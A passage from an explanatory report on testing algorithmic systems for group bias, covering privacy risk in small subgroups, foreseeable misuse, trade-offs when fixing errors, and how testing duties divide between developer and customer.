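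Collecting data on race and gender creates a privacy risk, especially in small subgroups. Some of FHIBE's subgroups contain a single image, so a published result for one of them would describe one person. Xiang and colleagues released some attributes only as totals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics to conceal whether a particular person was in the data. But avoiding group data entirely would hide bias. The health-care algorithm didn't use race, and Obermeyer and colleagues could detect its bias only because patients had reported their race to the hospital.

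Developers also can't foresee every use. Raji and colleagues cite research that found large differences between the intended and actual uses of algorithms in criminal justice and online journalism, but they still expect developers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse. A developer can test the most likely of these uses and forbid the most dangerous in its contracts. It depends on customers to test the rest.

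Fixing a system for one group can make it worse for others, but doesn't always. In the UK police test, a stricter threshold removed false matches but made the system miss more Black men. When Microsoft, IBM and Face++ improved their gender classifiers for darker-skinned women, their overall error rates fell and lighter-skinned men did no worse.

A fix can also lower accuracy on one measure while raising it on another. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the algorithm's target from total cost to chronic conditions, the patients in the top 3% of scores accounted for a smaller share of all costs (12.1% instead of 16.5%) but a larger share of all chronic conditions (14.8% instead of 10.5%). The new algorithm was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the purpose of the programme. Some patients would still lose a place to someone sicker, so after any fix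 the developer should test every group again, not just the one it meant to help.

### What the developer and the customer should each do

The developer knows how the system works and can spread the cost of a large test over many customers, while the customer knows who will use the system and how its errors will affect those people. This suggests dividing the testing duties between the developer and the customer accordingly.

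| | Developer | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | State the intended uses and the untested ones | Check that its own use is among those tested |
| Target | Explain what the system predicts and why | Decide whether that matches its own goal |
| Data | Run the large test across groups | Run a smaller test on its own cases |
| Settings | Publish error rates by group at each recommended setting | Use a tested setting, or test a new one first |
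| New versions | Repeat the test and announce what changed | Repeat its own test before switching |
| Errors in use | Collect reports from all customers and investigate | Record errors and give people a way to challenge decisions |

A customer can meet its own responsibilities only if the developer shares information. Ragnedda and Ruiu want public bodies' contracts to guarantee access to documentation, records of changes and incidents, and independent testing. They also want people to be able to reach a responsible human who can correct a decision.

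A customer's own test can't replace the developer's. If a customer tests 100 people per group and one group's error rate is 2%, another group's rate would have to be about 12% or more for the customer to reliably detect the difference. Most customers would therefore miss a smaller gap, even one that the developer could find by combining customers' error reports.
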